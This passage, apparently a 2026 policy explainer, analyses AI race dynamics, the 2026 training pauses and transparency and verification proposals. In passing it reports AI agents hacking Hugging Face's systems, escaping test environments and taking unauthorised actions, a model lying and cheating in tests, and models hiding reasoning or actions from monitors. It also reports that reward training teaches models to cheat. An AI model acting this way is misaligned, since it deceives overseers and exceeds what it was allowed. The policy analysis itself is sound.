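Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right" but added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If companies kept using their best models for research without releasing them, the race would continue and would be harder for rivals to see.

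### Whether the figures or the break-in made the difference

One way to separate the two causes is to look at the reasons people gave.

| Date in 2026 | Reaction | Did it cite a research speedup? | Did it cite an incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | *Pacing the Frontier* | Yes, as a danger ahead | No |
| From 20 July | OpenAI pauses some training | No | Yes, Hugging Face |
| 12 September | Amodei's first essay | Yes, as his first reason | Yes, as his second |
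| September | Altman and Musk endorse pacing | No reason given in their short replies | No reason given |
| 24 November | Members of Congress demand oversight | No | They cited staff warnings |
| 30 November | Amodei's second essay and Anthropic's delay | Yes | No, Anthropic ruled one out |

People cite the speedup in arguments about the future, but OpenAI's immediate halt in July followed an incident. A company that discovers its agents attacking someone else's computers has an obvious reason to stop them that day, while a rising speedup gives it no comparable reason to act immediately.

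The dates support the same conclusion. Anthropic's June figures were public for about five weeks before the break-in, and no leading company seems to have announced a slowdown in that time. In June Anthropic offered to slow down only if others did. By September Amodei was committing the company to admit evaluators regardless of what its rivals did, and was calling on everyone to slow down. The break-in happened between June and September, but work inside Anthropic also sped up further over those months, which outsiders couldn't see until November.

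Reasons given in public can also be misleading. A chief executive worried about a particular accident may prefer to talk about the pace of research, which is a problem for the whole industry. Amodei could cite a competitor's accident, and he wrote that similar but less severe ones had happened at Anthropic.

The effects of the speedup figures and the break-in may also depend on each other. Amodei thought the break-in had done little damage, but feared that in six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet. The faster AI improves, the sooner a repeat becomes dangerous. On that reasoning, the figures and the break-in would each have been less persuasive without the other, and it's impossible to tell from the record of 2026 how much each contributed.

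### From words to slower work

By the end of November, Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January and paused the general release of new frontier models. It also would not use a new frontier model for research on more capable models in the first 14 days after training it. Amodei called the pretraining delay of at least six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

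The Straits Times notes that the announcement followed METR's findings. But publishing METR's report can't have caused the delay, because the prospectus Anthropic filed ten days earlier already mentioned a delay of more than a month. METR's researchers had worked inside the company since August, so their findings may have influenced the decision before outsiders knew about them. Anthropic's executives also had their own data.

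Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so nobody can confirm how much it changed. Its author believes that Anthropic did change the schedule, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic still released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first pacing essay, and two more models ten days before its shares began trading.

Some critics who fear AI thought the changes were far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was nearly speechless at the 14-day wait. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a dangerous level once self-improvement takes off. Over six generations, 14-day waits would add 84 days, and even the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require would add only 12 to 18 months.

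OpenAI also said on 18 November that it had temporarily halted some training and delayed GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards, according to Inc. Russia. It gave a particular model's behavior as the reason and did not present the delay as a response to anyone's speedup.

Six days later, Axios reported that many employees thought such steps inadequate, citing more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI. Some believed the problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models, according to Business Today's *Stop training new models*. One worry was that reward-based training teaches advanced models to cheat on tests. Another was that some models concealed their reasoning or gave explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them.

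The employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Keeping models internal would also lengthen the monitoring lag and make rivals rely more on the figures each company chose to publish about itself.

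## Whether AI developers already race at full effort

By December 2026, nobody had shown that a rival sped up because Anthropic or OpenAI had published a figure for its AI research speedup. One possible explanation is that rivals were already moving as fast as their money, chips and talent allowed. If so, publicity can't speed them up, and any good it does comes without the harm of faster racing.

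### Who makes the objection

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published by AI Futures Project in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that he used to think announcing milestones would make rivals race harder. He had come to expect them to be "racing pretty much as hard as they can regardless". He also expected the Chinese leadership to find out about milestones through spying, just as Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did.

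Kokotajlo wrote that he wasn't confident that AI developers already race at full effort, and his post contains a reason to doubt it. He predicts that the leaders of an AGI project will hide their progress, partly because they fear competitors will race harder to catch up. If he is right, people who know the industry well think their rivals could race harder than they do now.

The objection assumes that developers already use all the resources they have, which is roughly true of the leading companies. It also assumes that publicity can't bring them more resources and that they won't cut safety in response to a rival's progress, both of which are doubtful.

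### What limits a developer's speed

Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent about $91 billion on data centres and other equipment in 2025 and began 2026 planning to spend $175–185 billion. Meta spent about $72 billion and planned $115–135 billion. Both companies made these plans before Anthropic's June essay, so the essay did not cause the increases. The plans show that a company that seems to be spending all it can one year may spend nearly twice as much the next.

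Anthropic and OpenAI depend more on outside money. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed in November, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). OpenAI needs funding to pay for computing power, and the Greek site Reporter.gr, drawing on Reuters, points out that each new capability can help justify the next funding round. A published speedup could do the same, allowing a company that already spends every dollar it has to spend more.

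Extra money can't immediately buy more computing capacity, because chips and electricity are in short supply. In February 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said he expected the company to be short of capacity all year. SK Hynix, a leading maker of the memory that AI chips need, had sold its entire 2026 output by October 2025. Microsoft's Satya Nadella said in November 2025 that the company had chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked powered buildings to put them in.

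While these shortages last, a developer that raises another billion dollars mostly uses it to outbid other buyers. That speeds up frontier research overall if the chips would otherwise have gone to a bank's chatbot, but not if they would have gone to another frontier developer. Over several years, the money also pays for new chip factories and power stations.

The limit on talent is loosening, because AI agents now do much of the engineering. More of the remaining limit therefore comes from chips.

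Governments have the most room to increase their effort. Participants in RAND's exercise suggested that governments could provide land, electricity, data and contracts, and no government is publicly known to have pooled its country's chips in a single project. Governments can also slow developers down. CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions* reports that Washington restricted two of Anthropic's strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then lifted the restrictions after a dispute lasting weeks.

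### How Meta reacted to its rivals in 2025

Meta is a good example of a rich company that could still increase its effort in 2025. In April it released the Llama 4 models, which disappointed many developers while OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek were impressing them. In June it agreed to pay more than $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new superintelligence laboratory. It then recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other rivals. Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A Meta executive replied that only a few senior people received offers on that scale.

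Meta's capital spending changed much less that year. Its planned spending rose from $60–65 billion in January to $70–72 billion by October. A company can hire people within weeks, but data centres take much longer to build, so the large increase came in the 2026 budget.

Some of Meta's new effort was drawn from other companies, since a researcher who moves from OpenAI to Meta slows one company while speeding up the other. But Meta also became a more determined competitor. It was reacting to rivals' products and its own poor results rather than to speedup figures, since no company had yet published detailed ones. The episode shows that a follower can try much harder when it sees it is behind, though a published speedup figure alone might not have the same effect.

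### When a developer would choose less than full speed

Even when chips are scarce, a company can choose how to divide them among research, safety and customers. Gan (2026) models this choice in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Three laboratories go through a takeoff, which begins with a model that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory devotes 5% of its computing power to safety, chooses a fixed share for capabilities research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

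A catastrophe at any of the three laboratories destroys the value of all of them. If no catastrophe occurs, one laboratory wins a commercial prize, and finishing a year ahead of a rival multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning against that rival by 2.5.

With Gan's numbers, finishing a month earlier is worth 2.75% to a laboratory: 0.25% because it gets its profits sooner, and 2.5% because it is more likely to win the prize. Against this, it weighs the danger from its own haste, which is only a third of the danger from all three hurrying together. It therefore slows down only if a month's delay by all three would remove a hazard of at least 3 × 2.75%, or about 8.3%. With N laboratories, the condition is

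V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where V is the hazard that a month's delay removes, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an early finish improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to gain. A common rule chosen to maximise the laboratories' joint profits would slow them down whenever V exceeded r, here 0.25%.

| Case | Computing power used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
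|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule for three laboratories | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three laboratories, a head start matters half as much | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Two laboratories | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three laboratories, a head start matters twice as much | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Four or five laboratories | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

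The objection that developers already race at full effort holds exactly in the last two rows. Laboratories there already put everything except the fixed safety share into research, so a more valuable prize couldn't make them go faster. When there are only two or three laboratories, they hold back because of the danger.

Suppose publicity convinced three laboratories that a head start matters twice as much as they thought. They would nearly double their research, but the chance of catastrophe would rise by only six percentage points, because quadrupling the computing power for research only doubles its pace. If publicity instead convinced them that a head start matters half as much, the chance would fall by 26 percentage points, so in this example changing their beliefs can do more good than harm.

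The 50% in the table is Gan's assumption, not a finding about real companies. It builds on a scenario by Kokotajlo's organisation, and Gan set κ so that three laboratories would choose it. The laboratories in the model also earn nothing from customers, whereas a real company that gave its customers' chips to researchers would lose revenue it needs to buy more chips.

The effect of extra competitors also depends on how Gan counts the danger. The table assumes that the total danger at a given research share is the same however many laboratories there are. If each laboratory instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, laboratories may do less research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in Gan's examples. The new start-ups built around recursive self-improvement would matter in this way only if they reached the frontier.

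Speedups can themselves change how much effort a company chooses. If the takeoff would last only nine months at the 50% pace, a company whose rivals devote half their computing power to research does better by either almost stopping or going as fast as it can. Gan finds no value of κ that makes half effort stable when the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months. A published speedup that made companies expect a short takeoff could therefore push them away from a moderate pace.

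The model also casts doubt on Kokotajlo's claim that developers race "regardless". When one laboratory cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, whereas rivals who raced regardless wouldn't slow down at all. The resulting fall in risk is only 27% of what a common rule would achieve. If the cut is small, rivals slow down when the prize is more than three times what each laboratory keeps whether it wins or loses, and speed up when it is less.

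Gan finds that if every lab immediately published all its research findings, none could get ahead, so they would all slow to the common rule's pace. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a July 2026 proposal, similarly argues that sharing all algorithms would remove the incentive to race for better ones. Publishing a speedup figure doesn't reveal any findings, so it doesn't remove that incentive.

### What the pauses of 2026 show

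OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026. In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, Heath (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI says it restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August.

After a configuration error gave another research model limited internet access in September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The company said training resumed on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how it moved this work into offline environments.

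Anthropic also paused some reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour, after its agents took unauthorised actions online (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). It had previously said it wouldn't need to pause as long as staff followed its safety guardrails (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). It also halted outside security tests of unreleased models and resumed them about a month later (The News International, 2026, *Anthropic resumes external AI model testing after security breach incidents*). In October it cut off its internal evaluations from the live internet until it trusts its controls (UA.News, *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests*).

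OpenAI also shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model disobeyed instructions and tried to deceive researchers in tests, and that OpenAI had been releasing models "at breakneck speed". According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November instead and claimed that it beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work.

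These pauses show that the leading companies can afford to slow down for a while. OpenAI was raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation when it released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's listing went ahead although its prospectus mentioned a delay. But Huamani and Chan (2026) reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that OpenAI had put off its own listing while it worked on safety, so slowing down may still have had a cost.

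The pauses don't show that the companies had been holding back, because a company racing as hard as it could would also stop for a serious fault and restart as soon as it had fixed it. OpenAI's 11-day stop in September fits this pattern.

A company can pause one kind of work without doing less overall, as OpenAI did when it moved chips from Astra to other models. Anthropic has delayed its next flagship model, but its smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News. Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are following them. This shifts effort away from capabilities, though Anthropic could reverse it.

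The objection that developers already race at full effort doesn't apply to a company that is holding back. A company that has postponed training could start sooner if a rival's reported speedup alarmed it. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay beyond January if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security. If a competitor announced a large speedup before then, Anthropic's decision would test whether publicity can make a company stop holding back.

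The slowdowns so far are weak evidence that AI developers don't take advantage when a rival visibly holds back. OpenAI announced its August pause about two weeks before Anthropic disclosed its own, and Anthropic didn't respond by speeding up its riskier training. But Anthropic had found similar problems in its own systems, so it might have paused anyway.

### Leaders, followers and newcomers

The objection is strongest for the leading companies. They want every chip they can get, and they can measure their own speedups, so they learn little from a rival's figure. In September, however, the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). The essay *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* argues that competition makes laboratories develop AI faster than they would prefer. If so, what the leaders believe about their rivals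 could still raise or lower their effort.

Followers have more room to respond, as Meta did. Publicity can also make them faster without making them try harder. An article in Lawfare argues that others rapidly copy, distil and reverse-engineer AI advances, so racing ahead often speeds up competitors. A follower that already uses all its chips would still gain from learning which research directions to abandon, but a speedup figure gives at most a small hint about that.

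The objection that developers already race at full effort can't apply to new entrants such as Discovery Loop, which start from zero. A government without an AI programme also starts from zero, and unlike China, it may have no spies to find out what the companies don't publish. Kokotajlo's point about Chinese intelligence therefore doesn't cover the countries most likely to learn something new from a published figure.

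### Cutting safety at full speed

A company that uses every chip and engineer it has can still go faster by doing less safety work. In Gan's model, a laboratory that devotes 95% of its computing power to research uses the other 5% for safety. By his formulas, moving that 5% over would speed up research by about 2.6% and halve the rate at which the laboratory learns to make its models safe.

That is a poor trade, and shorter testing would save far more time. Suppose a company takes four months to train a model and two to test it before using it to help build the next one. Halving the testing time would shorten the cycle by a sixth without requiring extra chips.

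In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave some testers from months to days. OpenAI said automation had made its tests more efficient, which may be true. The same month, OpenAI revised its safety framework to say it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. A speedup figure alone wouldn't trigger that clause, but the clause shows that a company can openly make its safety rules depend on what its rivals do.

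OpenAI faced a more recent choice between speed and checking when it resumed training in October. METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards. Three weeks after training resumed, the two organisations said they hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Waiting for that verification would have lengthened the pause.

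## Proposals for letting rivals and outsiders see AI research progress

When OpenAI resumed training in October, outsiders had to take its word that its security fixes worked. Several groups have proposed ways to give outsiders a better view of AI research. The proposals differ in who would see the research, what they would see, how soon, and how much a rival could copy.

| Proposal | Who sees | What they see | How soon | What rivals could copy |
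|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish measures of automation | Everyone | Figures on staff time, chip use, errors and AI's share of the work | With each report | Little, unless companies also explain what drives their progress |
| Report to the government in confidence | The company's own government | Similar figures, plus incidents | Within days for serious incidents, otherwise periodically | Nothing, unless the reports leak |
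| Inspection by a standards body | The body's inspectors | Whatever its standards cover | At each inspection | Nothing, unless an inspector leaks |
| Evaluators inside companies | A few assessors, then readers of their reports | Internal models, tools, records and staff | At once for assessors, weeks or months later for readers | Little, because companies can redact reports |
| Make nearly all research public | Everyone | Code, experiments and training runs | Almost at once | Most methods |
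| Closed data centres with resident auditors | American and Chinese auditors | Everything they need to check a deal | At once for auditors | Whatever researchers remember when they leave |
| Share internal models | Researchers at rival companies | A working model, but not its code | When the company's own staff start using it | The research speedup itself |
| Threaten sabotage | Foreign intelligence agencies | Whatever they can spy on | Unpredictable | Whatever they can steal |

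### Publishing measures of automation

A team led by Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI proposes 14 metrics for research automation and its effects, only some of which concern the extent or speed of automation. One of these is the share of research spending that goes to computing power. A rising share may mean that AI is replacing staff, although more expensive chips would also raise it.

Other measures concern oversight, meaning how well people understand and control the research that AI does. A company could record how often AI-written code has defects, and compare the rate for code that people checked closely with the rate for code they barely checked. In controlled tests, it could also tell an AI system to sabotage an experiment and see how often the company's monitors notice.

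The oversight measures may be the better ones to publish. If a company reports that it missed 30% of the sabotage in a test, lawmakers learn of a specific problem they can ask it to fix, and rivals learn nothing about the company's pace. But such figures can embarrass a company, and Chan and colleagues warn that companies may leave out weak test results.

In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP) responded to the employees' *Pacing the Frontier* statement with 23 recommendations. It wants companies to publish much more about how fast their research is moving, including how far their internal models are ahead of their released ones and how they divide their chips. It also wants them to show how much of their progress comes from better algorithms, better data or larger training runs.

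IFP thinks the commercial and geopolitical risks are manageable, because most leading American and Chinese companies probably already understand the general science. It makes an exception for breakthroughs that foreign companies lack, and would send some sensitive information only to the American government. Anthropic is more cautious about explaining what drives progress.

One of IFP's criteria is that policies shouldn't systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries. Its advice on publication fits this criterion poorly, because IFP opposes legally requiring companies to publish the technical figures. A company that published voluntarily could inform competitors that didn't and get nothing in return. Requiring every American developer to publish would fix this within the United States, but Chinese developers could still read the figures without publishing their own.

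Of all the proposals, publishing figures on AI research progress gives the most support to the first step of the argument that publicity fuels racing, because the figures reach investors and rivals directly. If every company published comparable figures, they would also help create the common knowledge that a conditional slowdown needs. So far, voluntary publication has done more to support that first step than to create common knowledge.

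### Reporting in confidence

Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report some measures to governments confidentially, including how they allocate their chips and how often AI systems try to subvert research. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks that cover internal models, and New York's RAISE Act will require the same from January 2027. However, IFP finds nothing in either law specific to automated research.

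IFP describes two bills in Congress that would go further. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to periodically send the Commerce Department a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report if an internal model, unprompted, showed that it could materially speed up or automate AI research. IFP also wants the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to place staff inside companies.

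Confidential reports would keep the figures from investors and rivals while letting officials check rumours of a sudden leap. This would provide much of the benefit of publication without alarming the public. But the officials themselves might be alarmed and respond by speeding up development, as some participants in RAND's exercise wanted to. Rivals also couldn't use the reports to check each other's promises.

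Demis Hassabis has proposed a standards body for AI, and in 2025 he suggested that an institution like the International Atomic Energy Agency monitor unsafe projects. A body that several countries trusted could tell each company whether the others were meeting a shared standard without passing on their figures. This would make promises easier to check and give investors little to react to. The comparison with nuclear inspection is limited, though, because nobody has an agreed measure of research speed, whereas inspectors can weigh uranium.

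### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the attack did come from models that OpenAI had not released.

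METR's experience with its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 shows the limits of asking questions from outside. METR sent Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI a questionnaire about the risk of losing control of AI. Every question had to clearly relate to that risk, so METR couldn't just ask a company to describe its training process. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact them. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss all the information. When they later talked to a wider range of researchers, many new considerations came up.

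On 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal tools broadly like those its own risk staff use, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its findings without approval, though Anthropic can remove limited kinds of information, such as customer data and certain details of model architecture. METR can say what kind of material was removed and whether it agrees with the removal, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

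METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic has two lower tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Unlike bank inspectors, who have legal authority, METR has access only because Anthropic agreed to it.

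Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators see this information and publish their conclusions. This protects methods, but the conclusions can still cause alarm. METR's November estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, for example, led many readers to expect recursive self-improvement sooner.

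An evaluator could cause less alarm by reporting only whether a company had kept a promise. METR could confirm, for example, that Anthropic had not started pretraining its next model before January, without saying how capable its current models were. Rivals would learn what they needed for a conditional slowdown, and they would learn it sooner. The timing matters because pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model can fail if the monitoring lag is too long. But the public would learn less about how fast AI was advancing and would have less reason to demand new rules.

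Outside evaluation works between rivals only if they all let evaluators in. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo, on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argued they fell short of Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention the pledge.

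Rivals also have to trust the evaluators. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays it directly. Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, and that some evaluators have objected to such commercial ties in an open letter.

Six people can't read everything that thousands of AI agents write, so they will need AI tools to search the records. Alan Chan told reporters that the tools investigators used on the agents' records after the Hugging Face attack were "super, super unreliable" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). An evaluator that relied on such tools could certify that a company had kept its promise when it hadn't.

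### Making nearly all research public

The AI Futures Project's AI 2040 plan is based on a deal in which the United States and China slow AI development and verify each other's compliance. The organisation recommends what it calls total research transparency, in which almost all frontier research becomes public immediately.

Companies would do this research in special data centres, which American and Chinese auditors would monitor. No person could view the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or certain other sensitive data. Anyone could request nearly everything else, including code and records of AI agents' reasoning. Anyone could also buy computing time in the data centres and run experiments.

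To make the weights harder to steal, the data centres would limit all outgoing data to about one megabyte per second. At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, would take over 11 days to copy, even if nothing else used the connection.

The AI Futures Project chose this option because it worries more about poor regulation than about secret projects. Most experts with the latest information work for the companies that officials want to regulate. If research were public, academics and competitors could point out mistakes.

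Openness could also remove some reasons to race. Many researchers think AI models are safer if they reason in text that people can read. But each company has a reason to explore models that reason in unreadable ways, in case a rival does it first. If all experiments were public, a company could see that nobody was doing this and decide not to pursue it. If somebody did succeed, everyone else would get the method too.

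The plan also considers more restrictive options:

- In filtered transparency, researchers work inside a guarded site with American and Chinese auditors, and the public may get redacted reports. Researchers can leave, and may take ideas with them.
- In algorithmic security, researchers and auditors live on site and can't communicate with the outside world.
- A ban on research that needs large amounts of computing power would leave no such research to monitor.

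The AI Futures Project very roughly estimates that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency, 47% under filtered transparency and 14% under algorithmic security. If that is right, filtered transparency, where researchers work inside a fenced site but can go home, would reduce the leak by only 20 percentage points compared with total transparency.

Total transparency would make promises much easier to check because thousands of outsiders could examine the records. But it would also give followers the leader's methods, making it easier for them to conclude that they can still win. The plan tries to contain this by limiting how fast anyone may develop new algorithms. Without such a limit, publishing everything could speed up every follower, and a secret programme could use the published methods without revealing anything in return.

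Closed sites with resident auditors would give governments most of the same ability to check promises. Investors and the public would see only redacted reports, which would avoid most of the alarm, but the public would have to trust that the auditors weren't overworked or biased towards the companies.

Total transparency could also hurt safety, because a company that can't keep bad results private may avoid experiments that could make its models look dangerous. Leading companies would lose valuable secrets and the United States would lose part of its lead, so both have strong reasons to refuse.

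### Letting rivals use internal models

Under a narrower proposal, called internal model transparency, a company whose own staff use a new model would also have to offer it to researchers at rival companies. These researchers could use the model but wouldn't see its weights or how the company built it.

The proposal argues that companies want to automate AI research because a better research tool helps them build better models of every kind. If Anthropic had the best coding model, it could use that model to catch up with Google DeepMind in science. But if DeepMind could use the same model, Anthropic would not gain this advantage and would have less reason to hurry. Companies could also wait for others to pay for better coding models, so the proposal predicts that they would all invest less.

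The author concedes that the proposal would probably speed up AI progress in the short term by letting lagging companies back into the race. Suppose AI makes the leader's research 1.7 times as fast and a follower's 1.2 times. If the follower used the leader's model equally well, its research would also go 1.7 times as fast, which is over 40% faster than before. The leader would slow down only later, if it did at all. Better coding models also bring in revenue, so companies would still want to build them.

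Having more companies near the frontier would also make a joint slowdown harder to arrange. The proposal therefore weakens the belief that automating research first will win the race, but it helps followers compete.

Giving rivals the same AI model that a company's own staff use would be easier to check than total transparency, because an inspector would only need to confirm that the models match. But the company might provide a weaker version or charge too much for access. Rivals could also train their own models on the shared model's answers, which would spread its abilities further.

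The author suggests that companies could also give independent evaluators access. Giving access only to evaluators would allow outside safety tests without helping competitors, but the leader would keep its advantage and therefore its reason to race.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence that depends on states seeing each other's AI progress. If one state seems about to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals can sabotage the project, for instance by hacking a training run or, in the extreme case, bombing a data centre. A state that expects this has less reason to race. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

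The threat of sabotage weakens the belief that racing can be worthwhile. But a state can sabotage only a project it knows about, and a faster research process is much harder to spot than a new data centre. Publishing a speedup would help a foreign government notice it, so a company that fears sabotage has a reason to keep its figures secret.

False alarms are another danger. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that a rival is making a dash for dominance, and a warning sign appears in 90% of years with a dash and 10% of years without one. About two in three warnings would then be false, because years without a dash are much more common, so a state that attacked at every warning would usually attack a rival that was not making a dash.

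It is also unclear what would count as a warning. Anthropic's index rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, and no value in between marks the point at which an attack would be justified. A threat to bomb another nuclear power's data centres may not be believable, and carrying it out could start a war. Even a successful attack might only delay the project and lead its owner to hide the next one.

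Confidential reports to a company's own government wouldn't reassure a rival government that is considering an attack. Inspectors from both sides could reassure it, but deterrence would then depend on the kind of cooperation it was meant to replace.

### Why a pause gets harder to verify

Gan found that a pause between two countries gets harder to police over time, because computing power keeps growing and a country that cheats can catch up faster. His November 2026 paper also explores what shortens or lengthens the period in which a pause can be policed.

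| Change to the main example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| It takes one month to restart development after a breach | 14.8 |
| It takes two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The countries are equals, and a breach needs 12 months of progress to be decisive | 12.4 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

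Shared safety research makes keeping the agreement less dangerous, so cheating becomes less attractive by comparison and both countries are willing to pay more for monitoring.

Near equals have less time to respond than a clear leader. In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's knowledge. It gains less this way as it closes the gap, so it needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. A follower with as much computing power as the leader doesn't need that help and catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which neither country would pay for at Gan's baseline cost. At half the cost, an agreement could at least begin.

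A very dangerous race can also make an agreement harder to start. In the scenario behind Gan's model, an immediate race has an 80% chance of catastrophe, but his main example assumes that governments see milder risks. If governments accepted the 80% figure, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than race, so its threat to restart wouldn't deter cheating. After about six months of safety research, a race would be less deadly and the threat would become believable. The pause could then hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

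These results complicate the case for total research transparency. Public records could reduce the resources needed for monitoring, which would lengthen the pause. But in Gan's model, halving the rate at which the leader's knowledge spreads extends the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, so spreading it faster would leave less time to respond. The model counts only the resources used for monitoring, not the loss of security that Coe and Vaynman describe, so it isn't enough to determine which effect would be larger.

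Technology could make monitoring easier without revealing much research. IFP lists devices that infer from a data centre's power use what its chips are doing, and AI inspectors that examine secret information, report only whether a breach occurred and then erase their memory. Inspectors could also rerun a small random sample of a data centre's work and compare the results. If each job had a 1% chance of being rerun, a country that disguised 39 forbidden jobs as permitted ones would have about a 32% chance of being caught, which is enough to deter cheating in Gan's example. Rerunning jobs works only for chips that the inspectors know about.

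These methods could give rivals the assurance they need for a slowdown without revealing a speedup figure that might alarm them. But none is mature, and IFP estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on the technology. IFP proposes a competition in which teams make mock agreements about how to use small clusters of chips, and win prizes for cheating without being caught or for proving that another team has cheated.
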